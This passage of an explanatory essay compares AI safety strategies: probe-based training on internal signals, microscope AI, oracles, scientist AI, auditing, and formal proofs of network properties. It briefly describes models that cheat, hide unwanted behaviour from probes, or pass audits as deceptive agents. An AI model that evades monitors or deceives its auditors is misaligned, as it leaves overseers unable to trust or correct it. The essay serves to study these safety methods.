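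Fel and colleagues argue that these failures are predictable and that a suitable new probe can usually detect them. But they trained the new probes on labelled examples and knew which attempts had involved cheating. Nobody has such labels for a goal that no one suspects. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that some researchers regard training on internal signals as taboo because of this risk, and that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of leading ones. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results will hold at the scale of leading models.

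Microscope AI has less need for such training, since nobody will use the model's behaviour. The training could still help with networks that learn facts about photographs instead of facts about the world. Fel and colleagues had a classifier meant to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays, but it could succeed in training by looking for the drains that doctors insert to treat them. An AI agent picked out features unrelated to the disease, and training then discouraged the classifier from using them. Accuracy on the hardest group of patients rose from 33% to at least 56%, the level reached with balanced training data. The underlying image network didn't change, so the method changed which knowledge the classifier used but added none.

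### Proofs about the whole network

Dalrymple thinks people's understanding of a useful network is always incomplete, and would instead have a computer check the whole network. People would state a property the network must have, and a program would look for a proof that the property holds for every permitted input. People would need to understand only the much simpler program that checks the proof, not the network or the proof.

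A tiny network shows how this can work. It takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

a = ReLU(2x − y), output = 3 − a.

The value of 2x − y is always between −1 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a is between 0 and 2, and the output is between 1 and 3. These bounds prove that the output is never negative, which a probe or a label can't guarantee. The proof doesn't require testing any inputs or naming the neuron.

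In large networks, simple bounds like these quickly become too loose to prove anything useful, and exact methods can take too long. Dalrymple's view that such proofs are feasible for powerful systems is a hypothesis. Safety requirements also have to be written in mathematics. This is easy for "the output is never negative" but hard for "this action won't hurt anyone", which depends on what happens outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for a model of the world, a precise safety requirement, and a program that verifies the system against both. If the world model leaves out a danger, the system may still cause harm even though the proof is correct.

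Proofs would help most with agents, which microscope AI avoids. But Dalrymple has also suggested that people keep only the parts of a network's knowledge they can fully understand, and use only those parts to affect the world. He expects this to work for models of the world but not for strategies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best play is beyond anyone's understanding. His suggestion is close to microscope AI, and the 11 numbers extracted for the Alzheimer's classifier are a small example. The two approaches could also work together, with inspection supplying part of the world model that the proofs need.

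### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | What the model may do | What people must verify | What failure looks like | What use remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Predict data, with no users or tools | That it contains no learned search, and that findings are true | People act on a false finding, or someone later turns an unsafe model into an agent | Knowledge for a small number of important decisions |
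| Oracles and tool AI | Answer questions and make suggestions | The answers, and that training doesn't reward influence | A persuasive wrong answer or a self-fulfilling forecast | Most intellectual work, with people taking the actions |
| STEM AI | Solve problems in science and mathematics | That it considers nothing outside its subject | It learns about people anyway, or its inventions speed up unsafe AI | Technology and medicine, but not alignment research |
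| Scientist AI | Propose theories and give probabilities | That the probabilities are sound and it has no goals | A confident error, or a guardrail that lets a harmful action through | Research, including alignment, and checks on agents |
| Auditing before release | Act freely once it passes | That it has no dangerous flaw | A developer releases a deceptive agent | Everything an agent can do |
| Training on internal signals | Act, after training on how it reaches answers | That the unwanted behaviour is gone and not just hidden from the probe | The model looks right to the tool and still misbehaves | Everything an agent can do |
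| Formal proofs | Act within proven limits | The safety requirement and the world model | A valid proof about a world model that omits a danger | Tasks whose safety people can state precisely |
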